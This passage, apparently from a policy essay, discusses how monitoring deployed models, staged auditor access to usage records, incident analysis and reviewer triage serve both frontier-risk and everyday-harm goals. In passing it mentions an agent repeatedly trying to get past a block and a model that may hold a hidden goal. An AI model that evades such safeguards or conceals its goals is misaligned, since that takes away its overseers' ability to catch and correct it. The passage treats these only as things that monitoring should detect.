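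The argument has limits. If a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, no safety officer at a bank or hospital can undo the damage, so the developer has to prevent it before release. A parent who asks a general chatbot about fever medicine at home also has no safety officer to rely on. Much of the uncounted harm may lie in private use like this, where the developer is the only organisation that could notice it.

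### Shared work and real conflicts

Monitoring deployed models serves both aims, because an analyst could search the same records for a cluster of wrong doses or for an agent that kept trying to get past a block. A good record would include the model's version, the request, the reply and any actions the model took with other software. Strauss and colleagues propose opening these records in stages. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection for what they disclosed, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Conversations about illness or suicide are extremely private, so the proposal depends heavily on whether its privacy protections work.

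Incident analysis is also useful for both frontier risk and harm from ordinary AI. Kroll and colleagues want developers to keep a traceable history of design decisions so that investigators can learn who accepted a risk and why, much as a flight recorder helps them reconstruct a crash. Investigators would need that history after a breach by an agent and after a death involving a chatbot. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its outputs, could also help with both, since it could reveal that a model has a hidden goal or that it relies on a patient's race.

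The two aims still compete for staff time when people have to read the records. Suppose a company's filters flag 4,000 possible cyberattacks and 20,000 possibly dangerous medical answers every day, and its 50 reviewers can each read 100 conversations a day. If they read all the possible attacks first, they have time for only 1,000 medical answers and leave 19,000 unread. Better filters would help with both queues, but until the company hires more reviewers, every hour spent on one queue is unavailable for the other.

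Reports of ordinary and frontier harms also call for different levels of secrecy. Doctors and pharmacists can correct a chatbot's dosing error sooner if its developer publishes the details, but publishing a way to get weapons advice from a model helps people who want that advice. An office that handled both kinds of report would need two sets of rules. If it applied the stricter set to everything, the public would learn very little about ordinary harm.
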